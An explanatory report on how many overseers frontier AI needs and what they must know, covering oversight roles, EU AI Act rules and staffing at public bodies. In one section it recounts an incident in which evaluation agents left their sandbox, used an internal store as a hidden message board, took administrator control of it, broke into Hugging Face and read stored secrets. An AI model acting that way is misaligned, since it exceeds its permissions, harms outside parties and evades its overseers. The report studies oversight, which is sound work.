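# Staffing and Expertise for the Oversight of Frontier AI

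## What is AI oversight, and who does it?

AI oversight is the work of noticing when an AI system, or the company that runs it, does something wrong, judging how serious it is, and acting on that judgement. Software does part of this work and people do the rest. People have to be paid, can work only limited hours, and know some subjects better than others. How many people oversight needs and what they must know have become practical questions for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

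*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A frontier AI deployment is any use of such a model, by customers or inside the company that developed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that an advanced model can do harm before its public release, for example when employees misuse it or when it acts harmfully on its own. The risk of harmful action grows when the model runs as an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, running commands and calling other software.

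An oversight function is a group of people whose job is to notice, judge and act on what an AI system or its developer does wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. An engineer who happens to spot something odd is useful, but she is not an oversight function. The paper also argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it. An organisation that gives them the responsibility without the power has only an illusion of control.

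### The four groups of overseers

Reviewers and incident responders work closest to the system. They depend on an automated monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that scans records of what agents do and flags some of the activity for a person to check. Each flagged item is called an alert, and on an ordinary day a reviewer works through a queue of them. For each one, she reads the record to compare what the agent was told to do with what it did, then closes the alert, passes it on or stops the activity. Even a harmless alert takes minutes to read. When an alert appears to show a real problem, incident responders take over. They cut off access, take machines offline, preserve the evidence and find out how far the problem has spread.

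The developer's safety, risk and internal audit staff mostly oversee AI indirectly, without working through the review queue themselves. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and help decide what the monitors should look for. Risk managers track what could go wrong and assess whether the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors check whether all of this happens as the company claims, through days of interviews, document review and meetings. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for one part of this work, in which people look at patterns over days or weeks and then change the system, whereas a reviewer corrects a single action.

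Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or examine its claims. METR, a non-profit research group, evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, and Irregular tests for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On an ordinary day, their staff run tests on a model the developer has given them access to, read the results and write them up. The work is narrow, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that outside assurance covered a developer's organisational controls or overall governance.

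Public bodies that oversee AI include regulators, state attorneys general and legislative committees. They spend much of their time reading incident notices and company reports, sending written questions, and deciding whether to investigate or penalise. Their legal power distinguishes them from outside evaluators. An attorney general, for example, can subpoena data that an evaluator can only request. The laws differ on what developers must report and to whom.

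### The three lines model

A company needs to coordinate these jobs, or two teams will check the same thing while nobody checks another. Most listed companies, especially financial firms, use the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. As Schuett explains it, the first line provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line provides expertise to the first, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in daily operations and gives the board of directors an independent view of whether the other two lines are working.

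*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) identifies the three lines in a company that provides AI services as the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department, and the internal audit department. Outside auditors and public supervisors are outside the three lines and more independent than any of them. A reviewer's place in the model depends on whom they report to. A reviewer who reports to the head of a product is in the first line, and one who reports to a separate risk department is in the second. This difference is likely to matter when stopping an agent would delay a launch.

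"Internal audit" here means a permanent function that reports to the board rather than to senior management, so the term doesn't cover every audit a company does for itself. Schuett's case for it rests on that reporting line. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risk is.

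Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Audits of the surrounding systems are the most relevant to staffing, because they test whether monitors produce alerts that people can act on and whether response teams can contain a problem under real conditions. Governance audits are cheaper, but a company can pass one even if its safeguards fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

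Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value is limited by the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. In a 2024 revision of his article, he also found that frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function or use the three lines. He relied on public information, and companies may have had such structures under other names.

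### One incident, from alert to inquiry

In the summer of 2026, an incident at OpenAI involved all four groups. OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off safeguards that its products have. The agents had instructions to solve the test inside an isolated environment, but they left it.

OpenAI described these events in a technical report that August. On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the store offline, a second alert led responders to evidence that the agents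 had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed fixes, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after a further alert on 19 July. Responders began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours after that alert, and during that time agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as keys and credentials.

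OpenAI then investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An embedded evaluator would have this kind of access on an ongoing basis. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited *New York Times* reporting that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That assurance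 covers what METR could publish, so it does not address the senator's complaint about what METR could see.

Monitoring capacity is the amount of activity that an oversight body can examine well enough to find problems. It was scarce here because three people with six days and one week of data can examine only a small amount, however able they are.

An auditor would instead start by asking why the controls let this go on for weeks. The ad hoc review described by Gomez and colleagues would suit this task. It is an unscheduled check that can give a board limited assurance within six to eight weeks. The auditor would ask what rule the on-call staff applied on 27 June and who had the authority to order a stop. She would also ask about late May, when an internal team had already seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident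 detection and response still did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

OpenAI gave part of this job to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which it announced on 21 July would oversee the review (OpenAI, 2026). An internal group of safety leaders that advises management also had a part in the company's safety governance. The remedies OpenAI has announced include severity levels that trigger escalation, clearer rules on who may pause or end an activity, and software that ends an evaluation when the staff it pages do not respond quickly. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its newer monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the staff on 27 June.

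California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident, but the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general opened an inquiry on 4 August (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, Deccan Chronicle reported. These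 inquiries relied on information that the company and journalists had already made public. Hawley was responding to OpenAI's own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the attorneys general cited press coverage in their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What "enough staff" means

It is hard to tell from what OpenAI has published whether it had too few people watching its agents, partly because "enough staff" can mean three things.

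Adequate staffing can mean enough hours for the workload, usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time employee, so two half-time reviewers make one FTE. It can also mean enough cover for every hour of the day, which is measured in seats. A seat is a post that someone must fill at every hour of its schedule, no matter who. Or it can mean enough competence for the person in the seat to recognise a problem when it appears on the screen.

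Suppose a company employs ten reviewers who all work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. They supply 400 hours a week, and reviewing the alerts takes 300. The company has more reviewer hours than it needs, but an alert that arrives at 2 a.m. on Saturday waits 55 hours until somebody reads it. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four FTE, before allowing for illness and holidays. This company could do that by changing the rota, without hiring anybody.

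OpenAI had a different problem on 27 June, when responders found the message board but did not conclude that it called for a stop. The company had at least some weekend cover, because responders investigated that day, a Saturday, and again after the alerts on Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. More responders with similar skills might well have reached the same conclusion on 27 June. Lack of competence is one explanation, and OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), safety, security and the later stages of training. But the staff on call may also have understood the situation well enough and lacked a clear rule or the authority to act.

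*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the capacity to oversee AI research as the ability to understand the research process together with the resources to control it, such as labour and monitoring tools. A headcount therefore measures only part of this capacity. The paper also distinguishes capacity from the oversight an organisation achieves, since an organisation can leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence.

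Local knowledge is what an overseer knows about one particular organisation, its systems, habits and people. Unlike general skills, such as a security analyst's ability to recognise network scanning, it does not transfer to a new employer. A responder would have needed to know what another team at OpenAI had noticed a month before to recognise the scanning of 27 June as part of a pattern. Gomez and colleagues expect a company's in-house auditors to build up such knowledge through constant contact with its teams, and they expect hired outside firms to have more difficulty telling whether a control works in practice or only on paper. However, in-house auditors have less credibility, because people outside the company may doubt that they can assess their own employer impartially.

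## What do laws require about the number and competence of overseers?

The European Union's AI Act has rules for the people a company assigns to watch an AI system and for the officials who check the company. Most of these rules describe what overseers must know or be able to do, but not how many are needed. One rule sets a number, but only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though less specifically.

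The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed some of the duties concerning overseers, weakened one and added another. Several duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

| Provision | Duty | Number of people | Effect of the 2026 amendments | Applies from |
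|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Companies that supply or use AI must support their staff's AI literacy | None | Weaker wording | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Two, for biometric identification only | Same wording, later date | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
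| Article 26(2) | Users of high-risk systems must assign competent overseers | None | Same wording, later date | As for Article 14 |
| Article 64(3) | The EU's AI Office must have adequate resources | None | New | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 70(3) | Member states must give their authorities enough skilled staff | None | Same wording and date | Already applies |

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before their later compliance dates, until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Some overseers will therefore work for years with systems that Articles 14 and 26 do not cover.

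### The people who watch a system

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The provider has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The amount of oversight required depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

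Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. OpenAI's on-call staff may have lacked that authority on 27 June. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) confirms that the deployer's specific duties on competence and training survived the amendments.

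Neither article sets a required qualification, a maximum shift length or a limit on how many systems one person may watch. Deployers must infer these from words such as "effectively" and "necessary". The Commission, the EU's executive, must write guidelines on applying both articles, so more precise advice may follow.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of overseers for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

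This rule sets the number of checks for each decision, not the size of the team. Suppose a deployer wants to act on 60 matches a day and each check takes ten minutes. Checking every match twice takes 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people. If the number of matches doubles, so do the hours required, without any change to the law. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI agents, such as requiring two reviewers to agree before anyone closes a serious alert.

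However, the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government that finds the second check too expensive in these fields can pass a law to waive it.

### Which frontier systems the rules reach

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that this category depends on a system's intended use, or on whether it is part of a regulated product. A frontier agent is therefore not high-risk merely because it is capable. A company that uses a simple program to rank job applicants will have to assign it a competent overseer, while one that runs hundreds of coding agents on the most advanced model available will usually have no such duty.

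The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption is still in place. Articles 14 and 26 would probably not have covered the internal OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, even if they had already applied.

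The Act places separate obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them detailed guidance on how to comply. But a customer who puts an agent to work is a deployer, whose duty to assign an overseer still depends on whether the use is high-risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents, because people deploy agents so that they can work without much supervision. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it, and failed to recognise that customers were exploiting its prices. An overseer who could override individual sales might have seen no reason to do so. She would have needed to look at weeks of sales together, which Gaube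 and colleagues call systemic oversight. Article 14 would require a high-risk system to be designed so that she could detect such anomalies, but it doesn't guarantee her time to look for them.

### AI literacy

Article 4 applies much more broadly than the high-risk rules because it covers every company that provides or deploys AI. It originally required these companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

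The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, citing the burden on companies, especially small ones. Mondaq notes that in practice a company can now comply by documenting its training and awareness programmes, without certifying that participants learned anything.

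This probably makes little difference to the oversight of frontier AI. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A responder could meet this definition and still not understand why it matters that a group of agents is leaving messages in a software store.

### The staff of public authorities

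Article 70(3) is the Act's most specific description of what overseers must know. Each member state must give its national authorities adequate money, equipment and people, including a "sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Between them, these people must have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. They must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Each member state must reassess its needs every year.

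Ludvigsen (2025), in *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law*, recommends this provision as a model for other countries. He compares it with the rules for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. He finds no legal requirements for the professions or skills of staff at either agency.

An authority staffed only by lawyers would clearly fail to meet the list's requirements, but no one could say so with confidence if the law required only "adequate resources". However, the member state decides how many staff are sufficient and also carries out the annual review. "Permanently available" is vague too. It most likely refers to lasting posts rather than round-the-clock cover, but the paragraph doesn't define it.

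A legal duty to have staff also does not ensure that they will be in place. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make this harder, because governing them takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments currently struggle to provide.

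Article 64(3), added by the Omnibus, gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a right to adequate resources to enforce the Act, subject to the normal budget procedure. The article does not mention staff. Only the recitals mention a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. Recitals give the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they don't create duties of their own. If the office had a good computing budget but too few engineers, it would be hard to challenge on the article alone.

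The same amendments gave the Office more to do. It now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected breach, it must say within four months whether it will act. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, which requires people who know what to look for.

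The Office can supplement a small team by appointing outside experts and auditors, borrowing investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them, and asking those authorities to carry out inspections for it. If it finds non-compliance, it can recover its costs, including staff costs, from the company. But the money arrives only afterwards, so the Office cannot use it to hire the people it needs to detect that non-compliance.

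An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for the types of AI these bodies assess, and an organisation applying for approval must specify which types it will cover. There are separate codes for biometric systems, systems that process text, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. The codes allow approval to be based on expertise in particular types of AI, whereas Article 70(3) treats "AI technologies" as a single subject. They don't set the number of assessors an organisation must employ.

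### Should the law set a number?

The main advantage of a numeric minimum is that an outsider can check it. An inspector can confirm that two people verified a match by looking for two names in the log, without having to decide what effective oversight means. A minimum also protects the team from cost-cutting, because managers cannot legally reduce staff below it unless the law changes.

Competence standards are much easier to argue around. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant. A company could retroactively defend whatever it had done as the best available option. Their position paper has no data on how companies behave, but the risk seems real when the law relies on words like "sufficient" and "necessary".

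A law can't easily set one number of overseers for all AI systems, because the work differs between them. Overseers of self-driving vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while those who oversee hiring or credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. For frontier agents, the right number could change whenever a company installs a monitor that raises more or fewer alerts. Adding a second overseer may also fail to prevent a mistake, since two people with the same gap in their knowledge can both approve it.

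If the law relies on competence instead, somebody has to check whether overseers are competent. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and been warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but oversight can fail even when every item is ticked. Alternatively, researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that need overriding. At a frontier developer, researchers could slip records of known misbehaviour into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

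Such tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they are expensive. They require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results for one system may not apply to another. It is also unclear when to repeat them. Langer and colleagues mention AI updates and personnel changes as possible triggers, both of which are frequent at frontier developers.

They suggest combining the methods, for example by testing people where a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. On 27 June OpenAI would probably have passed a checklist limited to monitoring, weekend cover and the means to shut things down. It would be safer to choose where to test people based on how much harm a missed alert could do.

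A legal minimum makes most sense for shift cover. A rule could require that at least one person with the authority to stop an agent be on duty whenever agents are running. Inspectors could check the rota, and lawmakers would not have to revise the rule for each new model. But such a rule would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff were already on duty.

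## How many people oversee frontier AI today?

The public bodies that check frontier AI are small. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has grown to over 100 technical staff, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). The EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). METR, which sent two people to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, has 30 staff.

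| Body | Staff and budget | Powers | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (year to March 2026); £66 million a year | Tests models by agreement with developers | Interim director since September 2025 |
| US testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff (July 2026); $10 million a year, plus a loan | Tests models by agreement with developers | No permanent director since July 2026 |
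| EU AI Office | 125 staff (late 2025) | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Just short of its target of 140 FTE |
| Germany's national authority | 100 FTE proposed (draft law, September 2025) | Can inspect premises, order withdrawals and impose fines under the AI Act | Unknown |
| METR | 30 staff (2026) | Tests models by agreement with developers | Unknown |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | 3 staff (February 2026) | Supports and guides other military bodies | 7 of 10 posts |

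### Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute's figure of 100 covers only technical staff, so its total headcount, including policy, operations and strategy teams, is higher. It has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It has tested over 30 advanced models, some before release, under access agreements with the major developers. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the institute has no direct regulatory powers. If it found a serious problem a week before a launch, it could tell the developer and ministers but could not itself order a delay.

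The US body, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its funding for the 2026 fiscal year was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

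ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. They probably differ because Transformer counts a 10-million-dollar loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and ABC News does not. At 1.3 dollars to the pound, the British institute gets about 86 million dollars, which is nearly nine times the American budget without the loan (10 million dollars) and nearly six times the budget with it (15 million).

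Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, but gives neither number. This suggests that the US centre has a few dozen people. Its budget of 10 million dollars fits that guess, since it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing if each employee costs 250,000 dollars a year including overheads.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The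 Information. In an organisation of a few dozen people, losing three senior officials could matter more than leaving three junior posts unfilled.

It is hard to say how much the difference in size affects the work. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. A larger team would be expected to find more, but the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, and the centre may have passed findings to the companies privately. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but neither the government nor the developers are legally required to listen to them.

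Some members of Congress want to give the centre much more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and provide 20 million dollars a year. FedScoop reported that he said at a hearing in July that it would need closer to 100 million, which would give it slightly more funding than the British institute.

Obernolte had earlier proposed an amendment for $100 million and then withdrawn it. FedScoop reports that he thought it impossible to know yet exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer attributes the failure to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Both may be true, but if FedScoop is right, the $100 million is a politician's estimate of the right scale. Nobody appears to have calculated it from the tests to be run and the hours each would take.

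The answer also depends on what Congress wants the centre to do. A separate draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have it license and supervise outside organisations that audit AI models. The centre would then need staff who can judge auditors' competence, and it could leave more of the testing to the auditors. The draft would also authorise 100 million dollars, so that sum could pay for either of two quite different workforces.

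### The European Union

The AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack, but most of its 125 employees may not work on enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the staff are spread over six units, including one for excellence in AI and robotics and another for AI for societal good. Two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, share the enforcement of rules that affect agents, but it is unclear how they divide the work. The total of 125 is therefore a poor guide to how many people could examine a frontier model.

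The target of 140 is in full-time equivalents, but the 125 is a count of people. If some of them work part-time, the office is further from its target than it looks. Both numbers predate the July 2026 amendments, which made the office responsible for many more AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reporting that slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities had left posts, including leadership roles, empty.

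The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models thought the AI Office was too small to enforce its rules. They proposed 100 full-time equivalent staff for the AI safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report these figures but give no calculation for them, so they are best read as informed judgements.

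The first proposal, a safety unit of 100 people, would provide roughly four for each of the 24 model providers that have signed the code. Some signatories would need far less attention because the code's heaviest duties apply only to the most advanced models, so the unit could assign ten or more people to each of the largest developers. A team that size could read a developer's safety reports closely and question its staff, but probably could not repeat all of its tests.

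The member states are also setting up their own authorities, mainly to supervise high-risk systems. Many were still deciding how large to make them when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time equivalent staff for its national body. But these authorities' expanded duties include running a "sandbox", in which companies test AI systems under supervision, and a help desk, whose staff answer companies' questions about the law rather than look for violations.

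### Outside evaluators and developers

Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR to argue that the AI Office is too small. METR needs 30 people to study little besides the risks of frontier agents, while the AI Office has to cover those risks and many others. The comparison is suggestive, but the two organisations do different work. METR invents new tests as well as running them, and the AI Office can hire outside experts to evaluate a model. METR's size is better evidence of how much evaluation is available to buy. In August it sent two people, a fifteenth of its staff, to OpenAI for a single incident.

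The table has no row for the developers. To compare them, an outsider would need separate counts of the people who review alerts, respond to incidents, secure each company's computers and do safety research, not just a single figure for "safety staff". The outsider would also need to know how many of the reviewers are contractors and how many are on duty overnight.

### The Pentagon's unfilled posts

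The US Department of Defense's Responsible AI Division is an unusually clear example of an understaffed oversight team. It is supposed to help the whole department use AI safely and lawfully. The department's AI ranges from target recognition to agents, so only part of the division's work is likely to concern frontier models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, reported on the division on 14 October 2026. The department had authorised ten posts in 2023. According to Military Times, it had filled three of them by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. The department has since accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

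The seven vacancies probably caused some of the delay in the 29 unfinished efforts, since GAO found that staff shortages had hindered the office from doing more. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the plan divided the 64 efforts among organisations across the department. Those organisations had to find their own people and expertise. A full central team of ten could have helped them but could not have done all their work.

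The division also had to organise a council where the military services could discuss shared problems with AI. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The division may have had too few people to do both jobs, or its managers may have thought the meetings less important. The count of three staff dates from February 2026, six months after the meetings resumed, so the division may have had a different number when they stopped.

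The reason for the vacancies is also uncertain. MeriTalk reported that a hiring freeze led the department to recruit about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. The freeze may have prevented the division from hiring, but that figure covers the whole department, and the posts had existed since 2023. The office above the division also moved within the hierarchy in August 2025.

At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon suggested another explanation for the department's difficulties. He thought it had enough people in charge but was often unclear about who was responsible for what. GAO's recommendations address both problems, since it asked for a written charter for the council and action on staffing.

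GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. Still, officials who don't know whether a system will be monitored are unlikely to have reserved staff to monitor it.

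### Why staff ratios mislead

Comparing organisations by the share of their staff who work on safety can overstate how many people watch what AI agents are doing. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees and describes 400 of them, or 10 percent, as working on safety. Of those 400, 250 research how to train better-behaved models, 130 work on security and policy, and 20 review alerts. Only the 20 who review alerts, or 0.5 percent of all employees, watch what the agents are doing.

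Counting research as oversight distorts estimates of the number of overseers more than anything else. Research may eventually make models safer or monitors more accurate, but researchers are not usually watching for an agent breaking into a server. Staff counts at public bodies have the same problem. The technical staff of the AI Security Institute test models, but they also study how to align them and how to make society more resilient to AI, so only some of their work involves checking a particular developer.

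Definitions of safety staff also vary. One company might count all of its security engineers, while another might count only those who protect its models from theft. If the first company moved 100 engineers from product work to security, its ratio would rise even if none of them saw an alert. An organisation may not know how many relevant staff it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit, found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills.

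Contractors distort the figures in the other direction. If the imaginary developer also paid an outside firm for 60 reviewers, 80 people would be reading alerts, but the ratio would include only 20 of them. Leaving out contractors can also hide the size of cuts. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon reduced the office that oversees its weapons testing from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. A count of civilian posts alone would have understated the loss.

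Even if the ratio were correct, total staff would be the wrong denominator, because it doesn't measure how much work there is to oversee. If the developer hired 2,000 salespeople, its share of safety staff would fall from 10 percent to under 7 percent without any change in oversight. The share would stay the same if the developer doubled the number of agents it ran, even though its reviewers might then have twice as much work.

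Dividing by the number of AI systems isn't automatically better, because a ratio is informative only if the people counted do the work it is meant to measure. The Pentagon's 378 uses of AI come to 126 for each person in the Responsible AI Division, but the division does not review each use. The military services are responsible for their own.

### Reviews with a deadline

Governments could require developers to submit a model for review before releasing it, and give the reviewer a fixed time to respond. This would place demands on the reviewer as well as the developer, because the reviewer would have to meet the deadline.

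Suppose a public body has 12 evaluators and 20 working days for each review. That gives it 240 person-days, enough for one thorough evaluation, which takes 200. If three developers submit models in the same week, each model gets only 80 person-days. More than half of each evaluation will not happen, even though the law has not changed and every deadline is met. The shortage could be worse in a specialist subject. If only two of the evaluators understand biological weapons, they have 40 person-days between them for all three models, regardless of the size of the team.

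The effect of understaffing then depends largely on what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. If the developer may release the model unless the reviewer objects, understaffing helps the developer, because the reviewer can't object to a problem that nobody had time to find. If the developer must wait for approval, harmless models get stuck in a queue, and the reviewer is pressed to approve models before finishing the review.

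Launch dates can have the same effect without any law. The British institute tests some models before release but cannot delay them, so findings that arrive after launch come too late to prevent early harm. The EU does not require approval before release. Under its code of practice, developers of the most advanced models send the AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale, or in some circumstances up to 15 business days later, so the office may start reading it when customers are already using the model.

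A review can weaken even while the law still requires it, as has happened at the Pentagon's testing office. US law still requires realistic testing of weapons, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons programmes, Defense News reported. The office's staff warned that the military services could use such programmes to avoid the required tests. GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the limits on its staff continued. Defense News attributes the gap to the 2025 cuts, but it is hard to say how much of it they caused without knowing how many programmes were on the office's list before then.

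More staff would not be enough if reviewers lacked computers or access. Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear how the AI Office would obtain the computing power to evaluate frontier models, and warn that using commercial cloud providers could create security risks. Even 100 capable evaluators would have to skip some tests if they had too few machines. A law that sets a deadline should therefore come with an estimate of how many models will arrive at once, how long each will take to test, and what reviewers need to test them.

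## How can the number of reviewers be calculated?

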